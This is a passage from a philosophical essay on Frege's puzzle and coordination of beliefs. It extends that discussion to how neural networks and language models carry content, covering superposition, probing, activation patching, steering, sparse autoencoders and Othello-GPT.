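After talking to the grocer, Fred has beliefs with these Russellian contents:

- ⟨Clemens, having died⟩
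- ⟨Clemens, =, Fred's neighbour⟩

These two beliefs are coordinated with respect to Clemens, so he can infer ⟨Fred's neighbour, having died⟩. The belief he got from the newspaper also has the content ⟨Clemens, having died⟩, but it isn't coordinated with his belief about his neighbour, so he can't use it to make that inference.

Heck suspects Fodor is right that coordinated beliefs share a Mentalese symbol, but thinks psychological explanations should not mention the symbol. A law about a particular Mentalese sentence would probably apply to only one person. A law about coordinated beliefs could apply to anyone, and it would still hold if people turned out to have no Mentalese and coordination depended on something else in their heads.

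Coordination involves much less than conceptual role, which on Block's theory determines a belief's narrow content. Fred draws different conclusions from his beliefs about cats than from his beliefs about dogs, but his cat beliefs are coordinated with one another in the same way as his dog beliefs. Coordination also gives the vehicle theorist a reason to ignore the colour of the ink, because a physical difference between two beliefs matters to psychology only if it affects what they are coordinated with.

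Coordination can help explain Fred's inferences even if it is only a matter of which inferences he can draw, because one fact about a pair of beliefs accounts for several things at once, including the conclusions he draws, the contradictions he would notice and his grief. The explanation may still seem circular, and Heck agrees that something must underlie coordination, but leaves open what that is. Heck also imagines a Fregean complaining that the explanation secretly depends on syntax, and has the naïve theorist admit that he doesn't always find the view satisfying himself.

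### Guises

Many Russellians add a third item, such as a guise, to the belief relation. Heck calls such a view representationalist if the third item is a representation that we can identify without mentioning anything like content, as we can identify a sentence by its form. Mark Richard holds a view of this kind. Heck calls the view crypto-Fregean if identifying the third item requires mentioning something like content, and tentatively puts Nathan Salmon, Braun and John Perry in this group.

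Heck uses the label because a guise for the whole proposition isn't enough. Suppose someone believes that Twain was taller than George Orwell and that Orwell was taller than Joyce Carol Oates. She can infer that Twain was taller than Oates only if she thinks of Orwell in the same way in both beliefs. How she thinks of Twain and Oates also matters, because it determines, for example, whether she would express her conclusion using "Twain" or "Clemens". So she needs a way of thinking of each person. A proposition together with a way of thinking of each thing it concerns is very close to the content of a belief as Gareth Evans, a follower of Frege, understood it.

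A guise theorist might answer that guises are not content because they make no difference to whether a belief is true. Scott Soames develops this answer in detail in *Linguistic Cognition, Understanding, and Millian Modes of Presentation*, where propositions are acts that thinkers perform. The proposition that Plato was human is the act of predicating humanity of Plato. One way to perform it is to pick Plato out by name, and Soames counts this more specific act as a proposition too. The two propositions represent the world in exactly the same way, but someone can perform the general act without performing the specific one.

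Soames gives an example from his own life. Shortly after he arrived at Princeton in 1980, he met a distinguished gentleman whom others called Peter Hempel. Months later he discovered that this was the famous philosopher Carl Hempel. He already believed the bare proposition that Hempel was Hempel. He now learned a proposition that one can entertain only by thinking of the man once as "Peter Hempel" and once as "Carl Hempel". The names are Soames's means of thinking of Hempel, and the fact that Hempel has two names is not part of this proposition.

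Not every way of performing such an act counts as a new proposition. Predicating humanity of Plato while dancing does not, because dancing is not a means of picking out Plato. Soames therefore has his own reason to ignore the colour of the ink.

Soames also applies the theory to Pierre, a Frenchman in another of Kripke's examples. Pierre believes what he would express by calling "Londres" pretty. He later moves to London, learns English without finding out that it is the city he calls "Londres", and denies that "London" is pretty. Soames says that asking whether Pierre believes that London is pretty does not single out one proposition. Pierre believes the proposition that requires picking out the city as "Londres", but not the one that requires picking it out as "London".

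The disagreement between Soames and Heck's crypto-Fregeans may be partly about the word "content", since Soames accepts that his modes of presentation affect what people infer. More seriously, public names are too coarse to distinguish some beliefs. Peter has two beliefs but only one name, "Paderewski". To separate the beliefs, Soames would have to count two uses of that name as different means of picking someone out, and we would then need to know what makes them different.

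### Is coordination part of content?

Kit Fine agrees that Frege's puzzle requires a relation between thoughts, but he thinks this relation belongs to their content. Heck compares the two views. Suppose the photographer believes that Hesperus is in the sky and wants to photograph Hesperus. The Russellian contents of her belief and desire both include Venus, and they still would if she wanted to photograph Phosphorus instead. So neither content, taken separately, shows whether she will reach for her camera. Fine, who calls his view semantic relationism, thinks there is a further semantic fact about how the two contents are related, whereas Heck thinks the further fact is about her belief and desire, the states that have these contents.

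Both theories predict the same behaviour from the photographer, and Heck suspects that we could translate either theory into the other. Heck and Fine disagree about logic. Frege thought that the contents of the premises and the conclusion settle whether an inference is correct. Fine can keep this principle if contents include relations to one another, but Heck has to give it up. On Heck's view, the proposition that Twain has died trivially entails that Clemens has died, because they are the same proposition, but Fred ought not to infer one from the other.

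This is less of a problem than it sounds, because everyone needs to distinguish what a belief entails from what a person may rationally infer from it. Heck points out that a single axiom is enough for a certain version of set theory, which entails Fermat's Last Theorem. Before Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, nobody who believed the axiom could reasonably have inferred the theorem directly from it. Heck's view only adds that rational inference depends partly on coordination.

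Heck also has a deeper reason for locating coordination in the states. Heck doubts that we can make sense of content without something that has it, hence the slogan "No representation without representations". Those who think propositions come first will find Fine's version more natural.

### How a mind could mark sameness

Neither Fine nor Heck says how a brain might keep track of which thoughts are coordinated. The obvious suggestion is that coordinated thoughts contain the same inner symbol. Millikan thinks this suggestion relies on an unstated assumption, and that Frege made a version of that assumption when he confused sameness in a vehicle with a representation of sameness.

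In *Images of Identity*, Millikan lists several ways a mind could represent that two thoughts are about the same thing. Peter Strawson pictured a knowledge map with one dot for each individual and a line from that dot for each thing the thinker knows about the individual. On this map, learning that Cicero is Tully means moving the lines from one dot to the other and erasing the first. A language of thought might instead use the same word twice, or join two different words with an equals sign. A thought might also point back to an earlier one, as a pronoun does. Some neuroscientists suggest that brain cells responding to the same object fire in synchrony.

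Repeating a symbol is only one possible way to mark sameness. Suppose you see an apple on two occasions, from the same angle and in the same light, and respond to it in the same way each time. This does not amount to recognising it as the same apple, because you could equally take yourself to be responding to two apples. But if you watch something continuously as it moves, you take it to be one thing even if its appearance changes completely.

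Millikan thinks Frege assumed that when we grasp one sense twice, we treat the two thoughts as about the same thing. She regards this as a claim about human psychology that might have been false. A "perverse deity" could have given us minds that grasp the same sense twice and fail to connect the two thoughts. A Fregean may reply that a rational thinker always makes the connection, but this only labels the connection as rational, and Millikan wants it explained.

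The same criticism applies to Fodor. Two tokens of J in Oedipus's head might be physically alike without being coordinated, if his brain does not use likeness to mark sameness. Millikan therefore looks at how the mind uses its thoughts. On her account, recognising that two thoughts concern the same thing is being disposed to use that thing as a middle term, the element that links two premises. If I believe that A is smaller than B and that C is smaller than D, I can conclude that A is smaller than D only if I take B and C to be the same. A marker of sameness is whatever feature controls these inferences.

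Neuroscientists have found in cats and monkeys that cells responding to one object fire together, but this synchrony could be a by-product of how the brain processes what the animal sees. By this standard, they would also need evidence that synchrony guides what the animal does next. Millikan adds that only the use for which natural selection favoured the system counts, because brains sometimes malfunction.

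She concludes that whatever a mind treats as the same inner word is the same inner word. Spoken words work the same way. Some English speakers pronounce "schedule" with a "sk" and others with a "sh". We count both pronunciations as one word because speakers treat them as one, although the same difference in sound makes "skin" and "shin" two words. So if someone accepts that Cicero is Tully and thereafter uses their two symbols for him interchangeably, they now have, in every sense that matters, one symbol with two shapes.

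This fits poorly with identities that people accept only tentatively, as does Kamp's claim that Thales would have to merge his two representations of Venus. Millikan considers a mind that logs its identity judgements so that it can undo them, but she finds it wildly implausible that anyone keeps such a log of every inference about their own mother. She is probably right about that case, but a short record seems quite possible for an identity that someone accepted five minutes ago.

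### Bob's two Chomskys

Bob's case is a good test of these proposals, because he remembers exactly the same about each of his two Chomskys. He can still reason as follows:

- This Chomsky is a writer.
- That Chomsky is a writer.
- This Chomsky is not that Chomsky.
- So there are at least two writers named Chomsky.

Bob reasons correctly, although his third premise is false. He needs to coordinate "this Chomsky" in the first premise with "this Chomsky" in the third, not with "that Chomsky". Guises made up of the information he associates with each man would be the same for both men, as would guises made up of their names.

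Margolis and Laurence respond by appealing to what they call mental orthography, the formal properties that let the mind reidentify a representation. Despite the name, these properties need not resemble letters. One could add them to conceptual role or, as Fodor does, use them alone. Millikan would insist that they count only because Bob's mind uses them to control his inferences.

We can use coordination to describe Bob's thoughts without mentioning spelling. The thoughts form two groups, and those in each group are coordinated with one another but not with any in the other group. The groups can be distinct even if nothing is true of one and false of the other, just as two perfectly similar coins are still two coins. A Fregean would need the contents of the two groups to differ, and it is hard to see what the difference could be. Fine can also describe the case, because he does not require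 coordination to depend on what each content is like by itself.

### Could the same defence save truth-values?

If coordination can rescue the view that the contents of beliefs are Russellian, perhaps it can also rescue worse views, such as the absurd view that the content of a belief is just its truth-value. A defender of that view could admit that Fred has many different beliefs with the content True and many with the content False, and claim that coordination explains what he infers from them. If this worked, content would hardly matter, and the Russellian's success would be worthless.

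Heck replies that the defence is unavailable if the contents of beliefs are truth-values. Suppose Clemens is alive. Then Fred has one belief with the content False, that Clemens has died, and another with the content True, that Clemens is his neighbour. They have to be coordinated with respect to Clemens, but neither truth-value has Clemens, or anything else, as a part. Russellian propositions do have parts, so we can say which parts are coordinated.

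The defender could put the missing structure into the beliefs instead of their contents. Let D stand for having died, c for Clemens and n for Fred's neighbour. From beliefs of the forms D(c) and c = n, Fred infers one of the form D(n). This describes his reasoning correctly, but the truth-values no longer help to explain it. Suppose Fred is also wrong about where Clemens lives, so that both of his beliefs have the content False. His new belief, D(n), might be true or false, depending on whether the person who really lives next door has died. The theory explains why Fred forms a belief of this form, but not why he forms one with this content. On the Russellian view, by contrast, the new content consists of parts of the old ones.

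Heck raises the same problem for those who identify the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The worlds in which Clemens has died and the worlds in which Clemens is Fred's neighbour do not determine all the worlds in which Fred's neighbour has died.

The reply assumes that beliefs have a logical structure and that what the parts of this structure are about helps to explain behaviour. Heck doesn't defend either assumption at length, but Fregeans cannot reject them because they need them too. If nothing depended on what the parts of beliefs are about, there would be nothing for senses to explain either.

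If we know only that Fred's friend Barney has a belief with the content ⟨Twain, having died⟩, we can predict almost nothing about him. This may seem to be a weakness of Russellian contents, but Heck answers that a single belief never predicts much by itself. Suppose Barney also has a belief with the content ⟨Twain, =, Fred's neighbour⟩, and the two beliefs are coordinated with respect to Twain. Then, other things being equal, he can infer that Fred's neighbour has died. This law applies to anyone with such a pair of beliefs, whether they think of the man as Twain or as Clemens.

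### Can two people share a vehicle?

Heck's law compares people by the contents of their beliefs and by which beliefs are coordinated within each person. It does not require Barney and Fred to have the same vehicle. Fodor, however, required concepts to be public, which he described in a passage Aydede quotes as being "the sorts of things that lots of people can, and do, share". Since a Fodorian concept is a pair of a referent and a type of vehicle, two people can share a concept only if their vehicles are of the same type. Aydede argues that Fodor has no way to say when two people's vehicles are of the same type.

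If vehicles had to have the same physical form to belong to the same type, everyone who has the concept *dog* would need physically similar symbols for dogs in their brains. Hardly anyone believes this, and Fodor himself rejected it. The alternative is to group vehicles by their role, meaning what causes them and what they cause. But Fodor had argued for years that no two people's representations have the same role, and this was his main objection to Block's theory of content. If he is right, the same objection applies to his own account of vehicles.

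Fodor might answer that only roles connected with meaning lead to holism, and that Mentalese symbols have a purely formal role, like letters of an alphabet. Aydede asks what could make two people's alphabets the same. We recognise ordinary letters by their shapes, which leads back to physical form. If shape doesn't make the symbols the same, it must be something like a tendency for people who have a belief containing the symbol for dogs to have another containing the symbol for animals. Such a role closely follows the inferences people draw about dogs, so it differs between people for the same reasons that the inferences do.

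Millikan draws an even stronger conclusion about Strawson's map, that if the same way of thinking requires the same dot, two people could never think of Venus in the same way, because one dot would have to be in both their heads. So Fred's two beliefs can use the same vehicle or different ones, but there may be no answer to whether one of Fred's beliefs uses the same vehicle as one of Barney's. The same question arises about two neural networks.

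This matters because Frege cases can involve many people at once. Aydede describes a crowd in danger, running towards the place where they think Superman is. They would not have run there if they had believed only that Clark Kent was there. More generally, people feel safer when they believe that Superman is present, but this generalisation becomes false if we replace "Superman" with "Clark Kent". The difference cannot lie in reference, and if vehicles have no types that different people share, it apparently cannot lie in the vehicles either. Yet ordinary people make and understand such generalisations easily.

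Fodor could say that people share contents but not, strictly speaking, concepts, and that psychological laws refer only to contents. Aydede objects that it would then be a mystery how we explain what the crowd does.

### Comparing people without matching their symbols

Margolis and Laurence think Fodor has better replies. Suppose Anne has one Chomsky concept and, like Bob, remembers only that Chomsky is a famous writer. Is her concept the same as Bob's first or his second? There may be no answer, and Margolis and Laurence see nothing wrong with this, because it isn't obvious that there should be one.

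They find another case more troubling. Bob associates one concept with the name "George Orwell" and another with "Eric Blair", and does not know that Blair was Orwell. Anne also associates a concept with "George Orwell". Surely her concept corresponds to Bob's Orwell concept and not to his Blair concept. But all three concepts have the same referent, and we cannot compare the form of Anne's symbol with the forms of Bob's, so Fodor's theory gives us no reason to prefer either match.

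Margolis and Laurence recommend that Fodor use the roles of concepts to explain what people do without making these roles part of what the concepts are. Anne's concept and Bob's Orwell concept both lead to thoughts about novels, which explains why Anne and Bob behave alike, whether or not we call their concepts the same. Public names also help to coordinate people, because Anne and Bob each connect what they hear about "George Orwell" with the concept they associate with that name. Unlike Fodor, Block would let the roles determine a concept's narrow content, but Margolis and Laurence regard this as little more than a difference in how to classify the roles.

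This suggests an answer to Aydede's question about the crowd. Each person believes that a certain man is nearby, and this belief is coordinated with beliefs that he is immensely strong and that he rescues people. Anyone in danger whose beliefs are coordinated in this way will tend to run towards him. A person who thinks "Superman" is a singer's stage name will not, and the explanation correctly leaves her out. Heck similarly explains why two people who believe that Hesperus is a planet both infer that the brightest object in the evening sky is a planet. Both have coordinated the first belief with the belief that Hesperus is the brightest object in the evening sky.

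We can explain why the crowd runs without returning to holism, because we mention only the beliefs that matter to the explanation. People in the crowd can disagree about where Superman was born and still run for the same reason. However, they can think of a property in two ways, just as they can think of a man in two ways. Somebody might believe that the man nearby has a property that is in fact great strength, without recognising it as great strength. We would then have to mention further beliefs, or connections with perception and action, to say what the other runners share.

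Schneider identifies symbols by their total role in a person's computations, so two people will almost never share a symbol. This is less damaging for her than for Block, because people whose symbols differ can still share contents. Her principle about unlinked symbols explains why nobody in the crowd recognises Clark Kent, but not why they all run towards Superman. To explain that, she would need something like the beliefs just described. Her method may also have trouble with Bob, because the total roles of his two Chomsky symbols are mirror images and differ only in that each symbol stands for the man whom Bob distinguishes from the other.

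Heck also worries that the computational explanations her view gives may not show people to be acting for reasons. Coordination is meant to address this worry. If we say that Fred did not take two thoughts to be about the same man, we describe how things seemed to him, not just how his brain processed some symbols.

Thoughts about oneself are especially hard for vehicle theorists. Everyone in the crowd thinks "I am in danger", which helps to explain why they all run. These thoughts have different Russellian contents, since each is about a different person, and if Aydede is right, we can't say that their vehicles are of the same type. Heck admits to having no worked-out account of such thoughts, but suggests that they might form a psychological kind because of how they are connected with perception and bodily sensation, not because of a shared content. The puzzle does not depend on thoughts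 about oneself, so they do not restore Frege's argument for sense. But vehicle theorists still have to explain what the runners have in common when each thinks "I".

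## What carries content in a neural network

No one currently knows enough about Fred's brain to tell whether he has one vehicle for his neighbour or two. Researchers can read every number in a neural network, but it is hard to decide which numbers, or arrangements of numbers, carry content. We also need to know what would count as the same vehicle occurring twice, because a thinker who can represent Twain does so again whenever Twain comes up.

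### Single units and whole patterns

The simplest candidate for a vehicle of content is a single unit, one of the components whose activations make up a layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports that early work on image classifiers suggested that some units encode attributes such as *red* or *vertical edge*. If units are vehicles, two activations of the same unit are two occurrences of the same vehicle.

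Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, argues against the view that individual units carry content. Researchers usually identify what a unit represents by looking for what the inputs that activate it have in common, which is often a very complicated property or a list of alternatives. And if the content of a pattern combines the contents of its units, adding one unit to a layer changes the content of every pattern, so two networks trained on the same task would rarely have states with the same content.

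Another candidate is the pattern of activation across a whole layer. In a layer of three units, one such pattern is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). If two patterns must match exactly to count as the same vehicle, the same vehicle will hardly ever occur twice, because the activations a language model computes for "Twain" depend on the words before it. If similar patterns are enough, we need to know how similar they must be.

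### Shea's clusters

Shea treats each pattern as a point in activation space, which has one dimension for each unit in the layer. After training, the points for inputs that a network classifies correctly often fall into clusters. Shea proposes that these clusters are the vehicles, so two inputs produce the same vehicle when their points fall in the same cluster. The weights leading to the next layer are fixed, so nearby points tend to affect that layer in similar ways.

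In the 1980s, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained a network called NETtalk to convert written English into speech sounds. Its output units stood for individual sounds. But in the layer between input and output, vowels and consonants formed separate clusters of activation patterns across the units.

Shea wants vehicles to help explain how networks succeed, even with inputs outside their training data. Two networks trained on the same task usually end up with quite different weights, depending on their random starting weights and the order of the examples. Yet both may have a cluster for vowels, and both will handle a new word if its letters produce points in the right clusters. In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) uses his account of vehicles to argue that such networks have representations.

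The obvious way to match a cluster in one network with a cluster in another is to compare which inputs produce points in each. If the clusters match, the networks share a way of sorting inputs, which is more like a role than a physical form. Such a match therefore may not answer Aydede's question about how two minds could share a vehicle.

Shea designed the theory for simple networks that classify inputs. He says it does not extend to concepts or to anything like Fregean sense, so we can't assume that Fred's two ways of thinking of Clemens are like two clusters.

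### Three features on two units

Researchers who study language models more often look for directions in activation space. They say they are looking for "features", a word that influential papers quoted in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* use both for something inside a model and for what the model detects. Here, a feature is a content, such as that the text mentions Twain. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features by directions, and the further the activations lie along a direction, the more strongly its feature is present. The same vehicle occurs twice when the activations lie far enough along the same direction both times, whatever else they encode.

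Suppose a layer has only two units but has to represent three features: that the text mentions Twain, that it mentions Venus, and that it mentions Chomsky. We can give each feature a direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

- Twain: (0.71, 0.71)
- Venus: (−0.97, 0.26)
- Chomsky: (0.26, −0.97)

If the text mentions more than one of them, the activations are the sum of their directions. To detect a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and adds the results. A positive total means the feature is present. For a text that mentions only Venus, the total for Venus is (−0.97 × −0.97) + (0.26 × 0.26), or about 1. The totals for the other features are about −0.5.

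| The text mentions | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total for Twain | Total for Venus | Total for Chomsky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twain | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Venus | −0.97 | 0.26 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Chomsky | 0.26 | −0.97 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Twain and Venus | −0.26 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three directions are the vehicles for these features, and neither unit is a vehicle for any of them. Unit 1 is positive for Twain alone and for Chomsky alone, but negative when the text mentions Twain and Venus together. There are more directions than units, which researchers call superposition.

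Superposition causes interference between features. A text that mentions all three produces the same activations as a text that mentions none, so the arrangement works only if the features seldom occur together. Large language models have thousands of units in a layer, so there is room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another and interfere much less.

### Circuits and weights

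A circuit is a part of a network that is causally responsible for some behaviour. For example, researchers have found circuits in language models that make verbs agree with their subjects. The same circuit operates on two inputs when the same components interact in the same way on both. But circuits seem to use vehicles rather than be vehicles, since the agreement circuit works on activations that carry the information that a subject is plural.

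Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a reason to doubt that the circuit also carries the content that verbs agree with their subjects. Suppose Maha always turns right when she is lost, only because she finds right turns comfortable, and this happens to bring her to her children's school. She conforms to the rule "take every right turn" without representing it. Likewise, a circuit could conform to a rule of grammar that nothing in the network represents.

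Weights are a more natural vehicle, since they hold what a model retains between texts, much as Fred's brain retains, while he sleeps, the belief that Clemens was his neighbour. Weights persist rather than recur, and a copy of the model has the same weights. As Shea points out, a separately trained model will usually have different ones, so it would be too strict to require two models to share weights in order to have retained the same thing.

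### Beliefs written in English

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses language agents, which combine a language model with files of observations, plans and goals written in English. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville whose residents are such agents. Each agent's program adds its observations to a file called a memory stream. The language model then selects important and relevant entries from the file and uses them to plan the agent's day. One agent, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked them what activities they would like.

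Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that the best candidate for an agent's belief that P is a sentence in its memory stream with P as its content, and that the best candidate for a desire is a sentence of the form "You desire that P". This resembles Fodor's theory, with English in place of Mentalese. Two sentences are instances of the same vehicle when they are the same string of characters, and this test is as easy to apply across two agents as within one.

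However, this may be the wrong test for Frege's puzzle. An agent's notes could use "Paderewski" both for a pianist and for a politician, without recording that they are the same man. The agent would then be in Peter's position, with one string where we need two vehicles. Also, a note has no effect until the language model computes activations from it, so we still have to ask what the vehicles inside the model are.

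### How researchers look for vehicles

To test whether some activations carry information about a feature, researchers can train a probe. They record the activations for many inputs, label each input, and train a simple classifier to predict the labels. In Yetman's example, a probe predicts from one layer of a translation model whether the input was English or French. If it does well on new inputs, the activations R and the feature *z* have positive mutual information:

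I(R, *z*) = H(R) − H(R | *z*)

Here H(R) measures how uncertain we are about R, and H(R | *z*) how uncertain we remain once we know *z*.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe extracts. A powerful probe might extract information that the later layers cannot. Yetman compares this to a treasure hunt, in which someone cleverer than you may be able to follow clues that you can't, but if a child can follow them, you surely can too. This is why researchers prefer simple probes. A failed probe shows less, because a different one might have succeeded.

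In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs, such as "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets", and copy some of the activations from the second run into the first. If the model now predicts "are" instead of "is", those activations carry information about a difference between the inputs that affects the choice of verb. But researchers copy everything those activations encode, so they may not know which information changed the prediction. If the prediction doesn't change, the activations may still have contributed to it, because networks often have backups that can produce the same output. Yetman gives the example of a house hit by lightning during a kitchen fire, which would have burned down even without the lightning.

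In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations, or hold a feature at a fixed strength, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the supposed content. This can show that a direction is able to influence behaviour. It is weaker evidence of what the direction normally does, because a strong intervention may produce activations that never occur in ordinary use.

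All these methods work best if researchers already have a content in mind. With a sparse autoencoder, they can find candidate contents nobody had thought of. They train this second network to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time, and then look at which texts activate each direction. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found directions for the Golden Gate Bridge and for brain sciences, among many others. When they held the bridge direction at ten times its original strength, the model wrote about the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and sometimes wrote that it was the bridge. When they strengthened the brain sciences direction, the model's answer to which science is most interesting changed from physics to neuroscience.

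These results make it likely that the directions are related to the bridge and to brain sciences. They don't show that the model's own processing divides the way the autoencoder's list does, since researchers train the autoencoder to produce such a list. Yetman also cites evidence from 2025 that probes detect representations more reliably.

### Harding's three conditions

A probe shows that activations carry information, but smoke carries information about fire. If representing something required nothing more, language models would face no special barrier to representing the world, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks for more. For activations to represent a property of the input in a given task, they must meet three conditions:

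1. *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
2. *Use*: the system uses this information to perform the task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

We can apply these conditions to Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on millions of transcripts of the board game Othello. The transcripts listed moves, such as A4, E6, B3, and included nothing about the board or the rules. Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained a linear probe to read from the model's activations whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". The probe succeeded, so the activations meet the information condition.

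Nanda and colleagues steered the activations to change a square from "yours" to "mine". The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which is good evidence that the model uses this information. Harding recommends checking that an intervention changes only the information it is meant to change, by testing whether probes for other properties still make roughly the same predictions afterwards.

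The same experiment bears on misrepresentation. After the change, the activations indicated that a square was "mine" when, according to the transcript, it was "yours", and the model predicted moves accordingly. This counts as a mistake only if the activations are supposed to match the actual game. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, argue that probes and interventions cannot establish this by themselves. Establishing it requires a theory of what the activations have the function of representing, perhaps based on how training selected them.

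With such a theory, Millière and Buckner would also study errors that models make without tampering. If a model gives a singular subject a plural verb, researchers can check whether a probe classifies the activations as plural. They can then shift the activations towards singular and see whether the model corrects the verb. The same test could trace Othello-GPT's rare illegal moves to mistakes about particular squares.

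*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the third condition as redundant for beliefs, and Yetman rejects it because misrepresentation need not lead to failure. For example, a driver who uses only the highways will do just as well with a map of Toronto that gets everything else wrong. But the map still misrepresents the other streets, so the example shows that errors can be harmless, not that something could be a representation without being capable of error.

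In Othello-GPT, too, the search for a vehicle depended on a guess about content. Li and colleagues looked for "black", "white" and "empty" squares, and could find them only with non-linear probes. Because the players take turns, a black square is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next. Nanda and colleagues looked for "mine" and "yours" instead, and found them encoded as directions in the network's activations. Mace and Roskies describe neuroscientists revising their accounts of vehicles and contents together in much the same way.

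### Representations or a look-up table?

Some critics doubt that language models have representations in any interesting sense. They suggest that a model might merely store a vast table of inputs with suitable outputs and retrieve an answer, partly at random, instead of working it out. Yetman argues that this can't fully explain how models answer, because a look-up table returns only what someone has put in it. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 does not contain the answer to 13 × 12.

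Li and colleagues retrained Othello-GPT on data that left out a quarter of the possible games. Its moves were still legal 99.98% of the time on games from the full range, compared with at best 99.99% before the retraining. In another study that Yetman discusses, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) showed a language model sixty numerical colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The correct name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they paired codes and names at random.

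To test whether the model had memorised the real colour codes from its training data, Patel and Pavlick changed every pairing of code and name but preserved how the colours relate to one another. The model did about as well, at 36%. It is hard to see how memorised pairs could produce this result.

A critic might answer that the table is fuzzy. Suppose a translation program groups English words by the pairs of letters in them. The word "kitty" is new to the program but shares letter pairs with "kitten", so the program translates both as *chaton*. Yetman replies that such groups themselves represent features of the input. That seems right, but it means a system needs fairly little to have representations, since this program represents pairs of letters and not cats. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether language models represent the world or only text.

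Success on new inputs does not prove that a system has representations, because Maha can reach the school without a map. For Yetman, a state represents a feature if four conditions hold:

- the state carries information about the feature
- the system can exploit that information
- exploiting it enables behaviour towards the feature that survives small changes in circumstances
- the state plays a causal part in this behaviour

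Yetman claims only that these conditions are jointly sufficient, not that every representation has to meet them.

The probes and interventions on Othello-GPT suggest that the model meets these conditions for individual squares, but it is less clear whether it represents the board as a whole. Millière and Buckner report later research suggesting that the model relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict. But Yetman's thesis requires only that look-up does not explain everything language models do, and these studies support that.

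### Features of the network or of the method

Even if a network has representations, the directions researchers find may not be its vehicles. A sparse autoencoder yields more or fewer features depending on how researchers set it up, and a broad feature in one list may split into several narrower ones in another. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers have no principled way to choose between these lists.

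Some researchers also doubt the linear representation hypothesis. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists several common assumptions about representations that others have criticised, including that a representation is a linear direction, that it stays the same across a sequence of inputs and across contexts, and that it is confined to one layer. The survey adds that a feature may not have a single representation. If the direction for Twain changes over a long text, requiring the same direction would make us miss recurrences that the rest of the model treats alike.

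Many researchers regard feature splitting as a sign that they have yet to find the network's true features. Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single correct list of features. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without having to decide which is the right level of description. Similarly, one way of dividing up a network might be best for controlling its output and another for detecting deception.

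This is a reasonable attitude for an engineer, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to solve Frege's puzzle by appealing to vehicles. Suppose a small autoencoder finds one direction for Twain, and a larger autoencoder finds separate directions for "Twain" and "Clemens". If neither set of directions is more correct than the other, we can't explain what the model does by saying that it has two vehicles for him.

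Millikan holds that a mind's own use of its symbols settles which of them are the same. This view suggests a better test. Researchers could alter what the activations encode about Clemens and see whether the model's conclusions about Twain change too. The result would not depend directly on how many features an autoencoder lists, though researchers would still need to choose the right activations to alter.

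## Reference and shared content in neural networks

Suppose two language models each have a direction that becomes active when a text mentions Twain. The two directions can share a referent only if each refers to something, and many philosophers doubt that anything inside a model trained on text refers to Twain. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this doubt in 2020 with a well-known thought experiment about a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. The octopus may come to use "coconut" just as they do, but Bender and Koller conclude that it does not know what the word means, because it has never been on land and cannot connect the word with coconuts.

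### Names in the training text

Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots* that this requirement is too strong, because people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. In his example, Martha has never heard of Barack Obama until a conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. Her only belief about him is false, but she has joined a chain of speakers of the kind Kripke described, so if she asks whether Obama is still alive, her question is about him. A language model cannot name anyone by pointing, but people who belong to such chains wrote its training text.

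Kripke also required that someone who picks up a name intend to use it as the previous speaker did. A person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark has left the chain. Koch assumes that language models have no mental states and therefore cannot have this intention. But he argues that the intention matters only because it keeps later uses consistent with earlier ones, and that a language model's design also does this. Developers build the model to apply words "in just the same way" as its training texts do.

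Koch's conclusion is about names in the text a model produces, and it doesn't follow that any of the model's activations refer to Obama. A photocopied biography refers to its subject, although nothing inside the copier does. In Kamp's version of the chain, by contrast, each link joins two representations, so a model could be part of the chain only if something inside it represented Obama.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, accepts that the names refer but doubts that models use words in the same way as people. For example, some training texts record a person describing a beach ball in front of her as red, which a model without perception cannot do. Green relies instead on J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a language, with sensitivity to its grammar. Green can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that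 it means that the dog barks. As long as he treats "mbwa" as a noun and "anabweka" as a verb, he has uttered Swahili words with their usual meanings. Dust that happened to settle in the same shapes would not form words. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words, including those such as "not" that don't refer to anything.

This argument requires even less of a model's internal states than Koch's does. The states must be sensitive to parts of speech, but none has to stand for dogs.

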